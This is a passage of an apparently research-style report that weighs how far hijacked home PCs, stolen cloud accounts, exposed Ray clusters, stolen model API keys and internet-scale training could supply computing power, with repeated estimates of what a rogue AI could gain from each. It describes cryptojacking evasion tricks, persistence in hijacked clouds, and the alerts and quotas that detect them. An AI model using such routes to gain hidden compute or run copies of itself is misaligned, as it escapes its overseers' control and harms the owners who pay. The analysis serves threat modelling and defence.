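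The owners of the PCs lost more than the thieves gained. Huang and colleagues estimated that mining by the part of the ZeroAccess botnet whose income they could trace earned about $8,000 and used about $20,000 worth of electricity. Symantec found that a test PC used 136 watts while mining and 60 watts while idle. At the electricity price Symantec assumed, the extra power would have cost the owner 29 cents a day.

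The operators of the ZeroAccess botnet eventually switched off its Bitcoin miner. Wyke (2013) calculated that 500,000 of the botnet's machines would have mined about $6,400 a day with Bitcoin at $100. Its fake ad clicks earned an estimated $90,000 to $200,000 a day. Wyke suggested that the operators might also have found Bitcoin too unstable or too hard to turn into cash, or that mining might have attracted too much attention.

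Pools could also refuse to pay a botnet. When one pool blocked the account of an operator called HitmanUK, the botnet flooded the pool's server and stopped everyone else from mining there for several hours. The pool gave in and restored the account.

### Coinhive

Coinhive, which launched in September 2017, let websites mine Monero on their visitors' computers. A site's owner added a short script to a page, with a key that identified the owner's account. When someone opened the page, the script loaded a mining program into the browser and ran it on several processor threads. The script stayed connected to Coinhive's servers, which handed out work and collected the results. Coinhive kept 30% of the coins and gave the rest to the account holder. Mining stopped when the visitor closed the page.

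Coinhive presented its mining script as an alternative to advertising, but criminals soon added it to websites they had hacked. Coinhive offered another version that asked visitors for permission, and said this version accounted for about 35% of the mining. The security company Malwarebytes found it in little more than 1% of the cases it saw, according to Krebs on Security (2018). *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) counted 836 sites that loaded the script directly from Coinhive and 940 that used Coinhive's servers but got the script elsewhere, probably to avoid blocklists.

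Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, found a way to measure Coinhive's income without access to its records. They connected to its servers as if they were visitors and requested new work every half second. Each piece of work contained a fingerprint of the payments to be included in the next block. If a block with the same fingerprint appeared in Monero's public chain, Coinhive's visitors had mined it.

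Over four weeks, Coinhive mined about 8.5 of the 720 blocks added to Monero's blockchain each day, or 1.18%. This required about 5.5 million hashes a second. If each browser computed between 20 and 100 hashes a second, between 58,000 and 292,000 browsers were mining at any moment. At $120 per Monero, the coins were worth about $150,000 a month, of which Coinhive would have kept $45,000.

Dividing $5,000 a day by those numbers gives between 1.7 and 8.6 cents a day for each browser that mined around the clock. A five-minute visit brought in at most 0.03 cents. Mining suited sites where people stayed long, and *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues, 2020) found it mostly on free film sites. The paper cites an estimate that mining earned more than advertisements only if a visitor stayed longer than about five and a half minutes.

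Such short visits would also make browsers poor hosts for an AI model, since even one gigabyte of weights would take 80 seconds to download over a 100-megabit connection.

### What remained after Coinhive closed

Coinhive shut down on 8 March 2019 without being forced to by police or security companies. It said the service was no longer economically viable. Monero's price had fallen by as much as 85% in a year, and a change to the currency's mining algorithm had also reduced the company's income.

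Later that year, Varlioglu and colleagues revisited 2,770 websites that other researchers had found mining before the shutdown. Only 24 were still mining, although a search for the scripts used by those 24 found 632 sites in all. Malwarebytes was still blocking more than a million mining attempts a day in May 2019, according to The Next Web's *1 million crypto-jacking attempts blocked daily, despite Coinhive’s demise* (2019).

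Like Conficker, the Coinhive script persisted long after it was useful to anyone. The security researcher Troy Hunt obtained Coinhive's old domain in 2020 and later began recording who contacted it. His *I Now Own the Coinhive Domain* reports that, two years after the shutdown, the domain still received up to 3.63 million requests a day and more than 100,000 daily visitors, from pages on more than 41,000 domains. Some of those sites were probably clean, because hacked routers could insert the script into unencrypted pages on their way to the visitor.

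Browser mining has since returned on a smaller scale. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers had put miners on more than 3,500 websites. These miners measured the speed of each visitor's device and adjusted their workload to suit it.

### Who earned the money

Mining malware installed on a computer can keep running after the owner closes the browser. In the largest study of this malware, *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified 1.2 million as miners or their supporting programs. They grouped samples that shared payment addresses, servers or other infrastructure into campaigns. Many mining pools publish what they have paid to each address, so the researchers could add up a campaign's income without knowing who ran it.

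"A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem" found payments to 2,235 malware campaigns, which had mined about 741,000 Monero, or 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation. This was worth about $58 million at the exchange rates on the days of payment. Together, the campaigns earned an average of about $12 million a year from July 2014 to April 2019.

Ten campaigns mined 60% of the Monero. The largest mined about 164,000 coins, worth $20 million, while 99% of campaigns earned less than 100 each. Criminals could buy a customised miner for as little as $13, but few managed to infect many machines and keep them mining.

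A campaign's income in dollars also depended heavily on timing. One campaign mined 22,520 Monero, worth about $5 million at payout, while another mined 20,694, worth only $38,000 at payout. The number of coins is therefore a better guide than dollar income to how much computation a campaign controlled, though an imperfect one because the difficulty of mining also changed.

The true total was probably higher, because some pools do not publish payments, including one with almost 5,000 accounts linked to the malware. The study also does not show how many machines each campaign used, so it cannot be used to calculate the income per computer.

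### Smominru's income per machine

Smominru was a botnet that spread partly through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. In early 2018 it was mining about 24 Monero a day, worth $8,500, and a sinkhole operation found more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, according to Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*. The botnet therefore earned about 1.6 cents per machine per day.

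This calculation assumes that all 526,000 machines were mining equally, which is unlikely. Proofpoint does not say how many were online at once. At the difficulty that Rüth and colleagues measured a few months later, mining 24 Monero a day required about 2.9 million hashes a second, or between five and six per infected machine. Their 2013 laptop computed 20 a second in a browser. For the average infected machine to have matched that laptop, the difficulty in early 2018 would have had to be more than three times as high.

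The income matches what about 145,000 computers would earn running all day at the laptop's speed, or about 6 cents each. Most of the machines were therefore probably offline, or the malware was using only a small part of their processors. Proofpoint believed that most of the machines were servers, so the result is only a rough guide to home PCs. The result also leaves out the operators' costs and depends on a Monero price of about $350.

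SecurityWeek reported a more optimistic estimate from the security group Talos, that 1,000 machines would earn about $90,000 a year from mining. That is 25 cents per machine per day. Fast processors that mine continuously may earn that much, but it is 15 times what Smominru earned per infected machine.

At 1.6 cents a machine, the botnet earned $8,500 a day, enough to rent about 118 H100s if each costs $3 an hour. A rogue AI could run a large model on those if it found a company willing to rent them to it.

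Smominru also survived an attempt to stop it. Proofpoint asked the mining pool to ban the operators' payment address, and the pool did so several days after the sinkhole operation began. The operators registered new domains, switched to another address at the same pool and recovered about two thirds of their hash rate. In August 2019 the botnet still infected more than 90,000 machines, according to Schick (2019).

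Mining pools can ban botnets that use them. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that more than about 100 machines mining to the same address can make a pool's operators suspicious. Users of criminal forums recommended keeping a botnet below 2,000 machines or hiding the bots behind a proxy. An AI that used hijacked computers for its own inference would not need a pool, so it would avoid this kind of ban.

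### Mining compared with other uses

Mining generally earned less per machine than the spam and proxy businesses did, though the figures come from different years and rest on different assumptions.

| Use | Income per machine per day | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, November 2013 | 0.3 cents | Low-end PC mining all day |
| Smominru, early 2018 | 1.6 cents | All 526,000 infected machines count equally |
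| Coinhive, mid-2018 | 1.7 to 8.6 cents | One browser mining all day |
| Storm's pharmacy spam, 2008 | 18 cents | Just under 40,000 bots online |
| Kimwolf's proxies, 2026 | 30 cents | One gigabyte relayed a day, before the seller's share |

Unlike selling proxy access, mining needs no customers, so any machine can start earning at once. Theft does not always pay better than mining. EggJagger, which the Sality botnet installed, stole at least $150,000 in eight years. That is about a third of a cent per machine per day if Sality had only its final 15,000 machines throughout, and less if it had more.

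A botnet operator can also combine mining with other crimes. Huang and colleagues expected mining to remain worthwhile as an addition to those crimes even when it could not pay for a botnet by itself. Criminals still combine them. Poireault (2026), in *New Malicious Campaign Delivers Vidar Stealer and Monero Crypto Miner*, describes a campaign that infects victims with both a data-stealing program and a miner.

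### What gives a miner away

Mining heats and slows a computer and may make its fans noisy. When Varlioglu and colleagues opened a film site that mined in the background, their test computer's processor speed rose from 0.8 to 2.6 gigahertz and its temperature from 47 to 85 degrees Celsius. They also cite measurements showing that mining reduced a computer's performance by up to 57%.

To avoid notice, some mining programs run only when the processor is otherwise idle, and others slow down when the owner opens Task Manager, the Windows program that shows what is using the processor. Coinhive's script let the account holder limit its use of the processor. But these measures reduce income. A program that uses a quarter of the processor for half the day earns an eighth of what it would at full use all day.

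Cryptojackers also hide the load that mining puts on graphics chips. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes server malware that alters the software that monitors these chips. Markovic's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports that another mining botnet had infected more than 3,400 servers by October 2026, most of them running AI tools.

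An AI model running on a hijacked PC would create the same heat and noise as a miner, but it would be harder to pause. A miner can stop within a fraction of a second and lose almost nothing. A paused model with 13.5 gigabytes of weights may leave the owner's programs short of memory if it stays loaded, and if the malware unloads it, the PC has to load all the weights again before the model can continue.

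## Cryptocurrency mining in hijacked cloud accounts

A hijacked home PC usually earns a miner a few cents a day, but someone who steals one key to a company's cloud account can have hundreds of servers mining within minutes. The cloud provider starts the servers on request and charges the account's owner, so the thief doesn't need to break into each one.

### Why one key can be worth thousands of PCs

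Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer. A customer's software orders these machines over the internet and identifies itself with an access key, which works like a password. Anyone with a copy of the key can order them too. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) warned that customers regularly publish such credentials by mistake along with their code.

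Intruders can take a similar shortcut through container systems. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. Companies often run many containers on a cluster, a group of linked machines whose control software decides which machine runs each container. If the control software is open to the internet without a password, an intruder can give it a mining program and have it run copies across the whole cluster.

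It would take about 8,000 home PCs without separate graphics cards to match the computing power of one AWS p4d machine. A p4d has eight Nvidia A100s, the data-centre chips of the generation before the H100. Together the eight chips can do about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for AI, while each of those PCs manages perhaps 0.3 trillion. The chips also share 320 gigabytes of memory over fast links, which is enough for the 119-gigabyte Qwen model from Palisade's replication tests.

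The account holder gets the bill because the provider meters usage by account, and the billing system treats an order placed with a stolen key like any other. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes the misuse of valid keys as falling within the customer's share of responsibility for security. Providers sometimes waive part of the bill, but they don't have to.

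### Tesla and TeamTNT

Tesla was an early victim. In February 2018 RedLock, a cloud security company, reported that intruders had found the control panel of a Tesla container cluster open to the internet without a password and were using the cluster to mine cryptocurrency. They kept processor load low and avoided well-known mining pools, which made them harder to notice. One container also held keys to Tesla's AWS account, so the open panel exposed company data as well. Tesla said it had fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it. Neither company said how many machines had been mining.

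The thieves in such cases earn far less than their victims pay. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) estimates that TeamTNT, a group that mined on other people's cloud servers, produced just over $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency and cost its victims more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar mined. The gap is wide because the victims pay rental prices for general-purpose processors, which are a very expensive way to mine.

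Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, based its 53-to-1 ratio of victims' costs to thieves' earnings on a single campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* reports that the campaign used more than 10,000 hijacked machines, and that Sysdig found the coins in 10 wallets but may have missed others. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Sysdig's longer account, Lang (2022) calls the full impact of such groups unknowable.

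For a thief who wants computation rather than coins, the victims' bill is a better measure of what was stolen than the value of the coins mined. At $3 per chip-hour, the $430,000 bill would rent 16 H100s for a year, while the $8,100 that TeamTNT mined would rent them for a week.

### How soon mining starts

Intruders usually automate the whole process. In 2021 Google Cloud examined 50 recently hijacked virtual machines on its service and found that 86% were mining cryptocurrency. In 58% of cases the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, according to SC Media. Google concluded that scripts had installed the software and that a person could hardly have intervened to stop them. Mechler and Rosenblatt (2021), in *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users*, attributed the attacks to poorly secured customer installations. Fifty machines is a small sample, and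 the 22-second figure doesn't show how long the mining continued.

Google's figures for 2022 were similar, with mining in 65% of compromised cloud accounts. A single attack could run up a bill of hundreds of thousands of dollars within days, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* (2023). At $3 an hour each, $200,000 would pay for more than 900 H100s for three days, if the provider had that many free and let the account use them.

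Intruders have also become quicker to exploit newly discovered flaws. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes mining software appearing on customers' machines about 48 hours after React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, was disclosed. Flaws in customers' own software accounted for 44.5% of the break-ins that Google Cloud analysed in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. The share due to weak or missing passwords fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Better password protection may have pushed intruders towards software flaws, as Google Cloud suggests, without reducing the number of break-ins.

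### The case of a million virtual computers

On 9 January 2024, police in Mykolaiv, Ukraine, arrested a 29-year-old suspected of mining more than $2 million worth of cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts, according to a Europol announcement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). Ukraine's cyber police said the suspect had used custom password-guessing tools to get into 1,500 accounts at a well-known American company and had created more than one million virtual computers (The Hacker News, 2024).

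The income suggests that far fewer than a million machines ran at once. OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) reports nearly $2 million over two years, or about $2,700 a day. If each machine earned 1.6 cents a day, as those in the Smominru botnet did, that income would require about 170,000 machines running continuously. At the 25 cents a day that Talos estimated for a mining PC, it would require about 11,000. Both rates date from 2018, and a virtual machine can be anything from a small share of one processor to most of a server, so the true number could easily lie outside this range. The million most likely counts every machine the suspect ever started.

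The scheme probably lasted much longer than most cloud hijacks. It began in 2021, and the provider approached Europol in January 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*. The arrest came a year later. But the scheme involved 1,500 accounts, so the suspect may have held each one only briefly and moved on when the provider or the customer noticed.

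### Miners that ask for AI chips

In a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, intruders with stolen administrator keys had miners running within 10 minutes of entering an AWS account. They first looked up how many machines the account was allowed to run, then tested the key with trial requests that launched no machines. They set up 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 and able to grow to 999. They requested ordinary processors for some groups and machines with AI chips for others. The largest machines of the types they requested have the following hardware.

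| AWS machine type | AI chips in the largest version | Combined chip memory |
|---|---|---|
| g4dn | 8 Nvidia T4 | 128 GB |
| g5 | 8 Nvidia A10G | 192 GB |
| p3 | 8 Nvidia V100 | 128 GB |
| p4d | 8 Nvidia A100 | 320 GB |
| inf1 | 16 AWS Inferentia | 128 GB |

Twenty p4d machines would have given the intruders 160 A100s. They probably got far fewer, because providers set a quota for each kind of machine. The quota for the most powerful AI machines is often zero until the provider approves a customer's request for more. Once the automatic groups could get no more machines, the intruders ordered others directly until they reached the account's limit. AWS does not report how many machines ran or whether any had A100s.

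The intruders also turned on a setting that prevents a machine from being deleted until someone turns the setting off. This could interfere with automatic clean-up tools, though a customer who knew about the setting could easily reverse it.

### ShadowRay

Quotas don't protect AI hardware that a company is already running. Ray is free software that spreads AI work over many machines, and companies use it to run models too large for one machine. It accepts jobs from anyone who can reach its control panel. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers this a feature because it tells users to keep Ray on a closed network, but many users leave it open to the internet.

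In March 2024 Oligo Security, a company that protects running software, reported that intruders had broken into hundreds of Ray clusters and were using many of them to mine cryptocurrency. Most of the machines in these clusters had graphics processors, and one had Nvidia A6000s with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The earliest sign of a break-in dated from 5 September 2023, almost seven months before the report, and the first miner that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists the campaign as last seen in March 2024, but that is the month Oligo published its report.

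Oligo's estimate that the machines might be worth almost a billion dollars in total is doubtful. The most expensive AWS machine that Oligo mentions cost $858,480 a year to rent, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,160 of them for a year, and A6000s rent for much less. One of the intruders' mining accounts ranked only 148th of 3,216 in its pool, although they may have had others.

Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) that a different group was exploiting the same weakness in late 2025. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were visible from the internet, up from a few thousand. Some were decoys, and only some of the rest were vulnerable or already hijacked. The group submitted an ordinary Ray job that ran its malware on every machine in a cluster, then used the cluster to search for other clusters, much as a worm would.

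The largest cluster described had more than a thousand machines, and 60% of it was running at full load. Renting it would have cost over $3 million a year, or about 34 cents an hour for each machine. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of a single A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of these machines must have been ordinary servers. At that price, $3 million would rent about 100 A100s for a year.

The group looked specifically for A100s. On one cluster, its miner seems to have occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's control panel showed the graphics processors as idle. The smaller of the two Palisade models is 13.5 gigabytes and could have fitted in the same space. The malware also tried to limit itself to about 60% of a cluster's processors, which left the owner's work running.

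An AI on these machines would have had to compete with other intruders. Trend Micro describes mining groups as fighting over "every hour of access" to hijacked cloud systems. The ShadowRay group's scripts shut down rival miners, blocked their mining pools and in some cases looked for any program that used more than 25% of a processor, which a running language model would often do.

Removing the group's malware from the web hardly slowed the group down. GitLab, a site where programmers share code, closed the group's account on 5 November 2025, and the group moved to GitHub, a similar site, on 10 November. When GitHub closed that account a week later, the group had a new one within two hours. The closures cut off the updates that hijacked machines had been fetching every 15 minutes, but left the miners running and the control panels open. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the campaign may have started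 in September 2024, more than a year before they described it.

### Stolen access to hosted models

A thief can also steal the use of a model that someone else is running, without needing any chips. People in the security industry often call this LLMjacking. AI companies charge customers for each token and use a secret key to identify the account. Oligo found OpenAI keys on the Ray clusters hijacked in 2024.

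Microsoft (2026) described recent break-ins at three AI systems that held such keys or had access to them. One was a LiteLLM gateway, which passes requests from a company's programs to various AI providers. The intruders copied the providers' keys from the gateway's memory and database, and also prepared the server for mining. At a second company, they altered RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with AI, so that it sent them each new key somebody entered. They didn't install a miner there, presumably because they valued the keys more than the server. In the third case, they used Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks, to install a miner and search for passwords.

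With stolen keys, a rogue AI would not need to find chips and send its weights to them. But the provider decides which models to run, so the AI could use the keys to run copies of itself only if it was one of those models. Otherwise, it could only use them to get help from another model. The provider also processes every request and can cancel a key at any time.

### What ends a hijack

A provider can end the hijack of a cloud account by suspending the account, or by cancelling the stolen key and deleting the machines, but no one can do the same to a million home PCs. The intruder may already have created other keys or users, as those in the AWS campaign did, so whoever cleans up has to find these too.

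Someone has to notice a hijack before it can be stopped. AWS detected the November 2025 campaign partly because the account's keys were suddenly being used from an unfamiliar network to make unusual requests, and partly because the new machines contacted known mining pools. An AI would not need a mining pool, but it would still have to request machines, and those requests could still expose it.

Spending alerts work no matter what program the thief runs. Google Cloud advised customers in 2021 to set up alerts for high resource consumption, and Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit. An alert only sends a message, so a thief who starts on a Friday evening may have the whole weekend before anyone responds. A hard limit stops the spending, but it can also shut down the company's own services, so some companies are reluctant to set one.

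Quotas limit the damage even if nobody is monitoring the account. They are least useful at the companies with the most computing power to steal, because an AI developer that rents thousands of chips needs a quota that high.

Thieves can also open their own accounts, which identity checks are meant to prevent. In 2021 Google Cloud found people collecting free credit through trial projects, fake start-ups and developer communities. When its abuse team acted against them, they quickly switched to projects on Qwiklabs, Google's training service. Identity checks don't stop a thief who has an existing customer's key.

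Few published cases include how long the hijack lasted. An intruder who starts hundreds of new machines on a stolen account raises a bill that the owner will normally see within a month. The owners of the Ray clusters were often already paying for their machines, so a miner that used the spare capacity might have added nothing to the bill. This may be one reason intruders kept access to some clusters for almost seven months.

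## Volunteer computing and training across the internet

Millions of people have volunteered the kind of computing time that botnet operators take without permission. Volunteers install the software themselves, leave it running and don't try to remove it, so their projects are a good guide to the most that scattered consumer machines can do for somebody else. Volunteer computing has worked very well for some scientific problems, but training a large AI model this way is much harder.

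### SETI@home, BOINC and Folding@home

The University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home in 1999 to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Its servers cut the recordings into work units of about a third of a megabyte. A volunteer's PC downloaded a unit, analysed it for hours without contacting any other computer, and sent back a short result. A dial-up modem could fetch a unit in about a minute, so slow connections hardly mattered.

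No PC needed another PC's result. If a volunteer switched off a machine for good, the server gave its work unit to someone else after a deadline passed. Wrong answers were a bigger problem. Some PCs had faulty hardware, and some volunteers cheated to climb the project's rankings. The servers sent the same unit to more than one PC and compared the answers, which used up at least half of the donated capacity. BOINC, the general-purpose software that grew out of SETI@home, can skip most of these duplicates for machines with a good record.

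Folding@home, which began at Stanford in 2000, simulates how proteins move. Each simulation is a chain of work units, each continuing from the last, but the project runs many chains at once, so losing a machine delays only one chain. Volunteers rushed to join early in the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the project peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. About 2,500 H100s can in theory match that speed at the 16-bit precision common in AI, though Folding@home's calculations needed higher precision.

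### Why plain training would take 5,000 years

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In data-parallel training, each machine has a copy of the model and processes different text. It computes a gradient, which describes how each weight should change to predict that text better. The machines then exchange and average their gradients, and each applies the same update to its copy. A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights, and no machine can start the next step until the exchange is complete.

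Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, if every machine had a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second:

- number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens / 63 million tokens per update ≈ 235,000
- time per update: 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days
- total: 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 covers sending the gradient and receiving the average. More machines would speed up the calculation, but each would still have to exchange a full gradient at every step. The example also leaves out memory limits. The weights alone take up 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits each, far more than a home PC can hold in memory.

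Large AI companies can avoid slow internet connections by laying their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 data centres, with links of 6 petabits a second between them, 100 million times a home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

### Sending less data

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each machine, or group of machines in one place, starts from the same weights and trains alone for many steps. The groups then average how far their weights have moved. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, write the simplest version as:

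new weights = old weights + η × average of (local weights − old weights)

Here η sets how far the shared model moves. The usual version also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next. If the groups exchange data once every 500 steps, the 5,000 years drop to ten.

Compression reduces the time further. The groups that trained Covenant-72B over the internet sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so they sent 64 × 14 bits instead of 4,096 × 32, about 146 times less. Each group stored what it had left out and added most of it to its next update. They also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, which brought the total saving to about 4,400-fold. The same saving would reduce Epoch AI's 5,000 years to a little over one year.

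These methods make the model learn less from the same computation. In *LACCO* (2026), DiLoCo's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 2.941 with two copies of a small model to 3.143 with 16. Horoi and colleagues, who tested up to 128 copies, substantially narrowed the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary data-parallel training by combining the updates in a better way. Waiting longer between exchanges can also hurt larger models more. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), going from 100 to 1,000 local steps between exchanges barely affected a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt one with 600 million.

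Epoch AI converts the loss in quality into extra computation. Going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, so the developers need 1.5 times as much to get the same result. Extending this to 10,000 groups gives a factor of about six. This is a long extrapolation from eight, but even needing six times the computation might not deter someone who pays nothing for the machines.

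### Splitting the model

DiLoCo still requires each group to hold the whole model. The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers and pass intermediate results from one machine to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each machine would have had to send 671 megabits to the next, which takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The researchers restricted the model's internal signals so that each machine could send about a hundredth as much data without losing any information.

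The restriction also limits what the model can represent, although Avraham and colleagues found no harm to training. Epoch AI notes that as a model's layers get wider, the data passed between layers grows in proportion to the width, but the computation grows with the square of the width. Machines training larger models this way therefore spend relatively less time waiting for data.

### What people have trained over the internet

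Three completed runs show how much these methods have progressed. The table's computation figure for Covenant-72B is an estimate based on the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Hardware at one time | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 groups, usually of 8 B200s | About 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
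| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of Pluralis' own | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |

The company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 using DiLoCo. Its groups of machines each trained locally for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computation to train.

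Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, is the largest known finished run of its kind (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Its groups computed for 20 minutes at a time and spent only 70 seconds on each exchange. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as the sort of model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

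Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run, so its developers needed a way to catch bad or copied work. Their software tested whether a group's update improved the model on a small sample of text. Duplicating all the work, as SETI@home did, would have taken much more computing power. On average, 24.4 groups submitted updates each round and the software used 16.9 of those updates, leaving about 30% unused. The surplus was partly deliberate, because spare groups could quickly replace any that left.

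The run provides little evidence about home computers, however. A B200 is a newer and faster data-centre chip than the H100, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The groups also exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, which Cloudflare could have switched off.

### INTELLECT-2 and work that divides easily

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, released in 2025, on scattered machines using reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes helped improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Most nodes generated attempts at problems, and a smaller set of machines used those attempts to update the weights.

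Generating attempts is much more like SETI@home's work. A node can work on a problem alone, using weights that are a few updates old, and return only text. The nodes that generated attempts supplied four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. But each still needed enough memory for the model and had to receive new weights regularly.

Another way to avoid constant exchange is to let people train separately and keep only the best result. In a 70-day contest in 2026, participants repeatedly tried to improve a shared 10-billion-parameter model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*. Of 2,163 challengers, only 203 beat the current best version. The training that went into the others contributed nothing directly to the final model.

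### How machines came and went in the Pluralis run

The Pluralis run, from May to June 2026, is the best evidence on consumer graphics cards. In total, 330 machines contributed, but only about 61 did so at any one time, so a cumulative count would overstate the network's size more than fivefold. Machines left 607 times in about five weeks, though some later returned, and the average stay was roughly three and a half days.

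The training survived this turnover. At one point many contributors left at once, but the loss recovered within a few thousand steps. In separate tests on a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. The network used its hardware 63% as efficiently as a group of H100s in one data centre.

But the network was small. Its graphics chips had a combined theoretical speed of about 40 H100s, but 25 H100s in one place would have done the same work. More than 30% of that speed came from machines that Pluralis ran itself. Pluralis also chose not to add machines to the slowest part of the model, because more copies of that part would have increased the risk of their weights drifting apart.

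Each contributor's machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200-megabit download connection. Few of the PCs in past botnets would have met these requirements. The median contributed machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, which suggests that many were rented servers or powerful workstations.

The run also depended on a single server, a weakness it shared with some botnets. The server admitted new machines and issued the credentials they used to identify themselves to one another. These credentials expired quickly, so if the police had seized the server, the machines would probably soon have stopped working together.

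*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind training system that copes better with failures. A central synchroniser combines updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the rest. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips in 16 groups, the chips spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% when they all trained as one group. But the simulation assumed that each chip would fail only about once a year, whereas Pluralis' contributors left after a few days.

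### The gap to frontier training

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest conventional runs, such as Grok 4's. It also estimated that the network training Covenant-72B reached 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

The second comparison probably overstates Covenant's speed. With all 20 groups taking part, the network processed about 236 million tokens in each round of just over 21 minutes. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, which may reflect what the chips could do in theory. Using the lower figure, the data centre was almost 4,000 times as fast as the network.

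The computation used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the computation used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen by 2030, because developers would have to find so many machines. It estimates that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

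The low end of that range comes from Folding@home. Its peak speed, sustained for 100 days, would supply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4, assuming all the volunteers stayed and the machines lost no time to communication. The high end comes from the roughly $30 billion of equipment that mines Bitcoin, which shows how much hardware people will buy if they are paid. Progress in 2026 has been slower than the trend. At twentyfold growth, a training run would have reached around 10^25 FLOP by now, but Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that.

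### Running a model on several home machines

Running a finished model across several machines requires less communication than training one, because the machines never exchange gradients. BigScience's *Petals* software runs models too large for one consumer graphics card. Each volunteer's machine loads some of the model's layers, and a user's request passes through a chain of machines that together hold them all. The project reports up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and up to 4 for Falcon with 180 billion.

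Delays between machines cause much of this slowness, as in the example of a model split across TV boxes. Contributors in the Pluralis run had a median network delay of 28 milliseconds. A chain of seven such links would add about a fifth of a second per token, limiting the model to about five tokens a second even if computation took no time.

Six tokens a second is fast enough for a chat but slow for an AI agent, which may write thousands of tokens before it acts. At that speed, 10,000 tokens take about 28 minutes. The network can handle other requests in the meantime, so its total output can be much higher, but each task remains slow.

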